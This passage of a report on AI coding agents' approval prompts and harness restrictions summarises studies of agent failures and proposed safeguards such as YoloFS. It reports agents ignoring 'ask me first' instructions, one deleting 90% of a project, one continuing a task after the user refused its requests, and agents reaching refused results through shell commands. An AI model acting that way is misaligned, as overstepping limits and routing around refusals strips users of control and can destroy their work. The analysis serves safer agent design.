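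Users contributed to fewer of the reported failures than the harness, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls and enforces any restrictions on them. Problems with the harness contributed to 218 reports and problems with the model to 168. The harness's restrictions can also lead people to remove protection. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

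### Telling an agent to ask and making it stop

With an approval prompt, the harness doesn't run the action until the user has decided. A user might expect the instruction "ask me before you delete anything" to work the same way, but it is only text that the model reads, and the model may not follow it.

Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38, the model ignored an instruction it had been given. In 28, the instruction was lost when the harness shortened a long conversation to save space, which even a perfectly obedient model couldn't have prevented. A model can also ignore standing instructions in a project file, and Wang and colleagues compare relying on them to asking the agent to promise to behave.

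Users can't always tell which kind of protection they have. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, for example, didn't prevent the unapproved email draft that Michael and Roesner reported. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study used Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but continued the task. The interviewee believed it had worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that it may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee had no way of knowing.

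Enforced stops also have gaps. In 77 of the damage reports, restrictions covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the shell, where the agent can run almost any command. If the user refused to let it open a file with the built-in tool, it could still read the file with a shell command. Rules that block particular commands have a similar weakness, because blocking the usual delete command doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the file. Refusing an action therefore doesn't necessarily stop the agent from trying to get the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

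In auto mode, when the reviewer blocks an action, the harness doesn't run it, and the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent might disobey, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

Zhong and colleagues propose enforcing approval in the file system. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work freely but holds back its changes until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. It asks the user beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, since nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision, so a careful user could have rejected them. This wouldn't help with sending an email or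 buying a plane ticket, because the result is out of the user's control once the action has run.

### From approval to trust

Logs precisely record what users did, but not what they believed. A programmer may approve a command because they trust the agent, because they have a backup or because it is late. Claude Code's logs have probably revealed even less about trust since the default changed in August 2026, because users no longer have to opt in to running without approval prompts.

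The test with the dangerous command comes closer to measuring misplaced trust, because it compares people's decisions with a known right answer. But Anthropic doesn't report asking the testers what they believed. Some may have misplaced their trust in the command by judging it safe, but others may not have read it, or may have seen the danger and assumed that a test environment couldn't be harmed.

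The damage reports describe many users who relied on an agent when they shouldn't have, but almost none who distrusted one needlessly, because rejecting an agent's good work doesn't cause an accident to report. The reports therefore can't show whether users trust agents too much overall.

Salerno and colleagues did ask about trust, and 57.0% of survey respondents said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. Among all 115 respondents, 73.0% believed that they fully understood what agents do, yet 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents took the actions they reported. One interviewee trusted the tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Nobody checked these beliefs against what the agents had done. A product could check them by occasionally asking users how sure they are about an action they have just approved and comparing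 their answers with the result.
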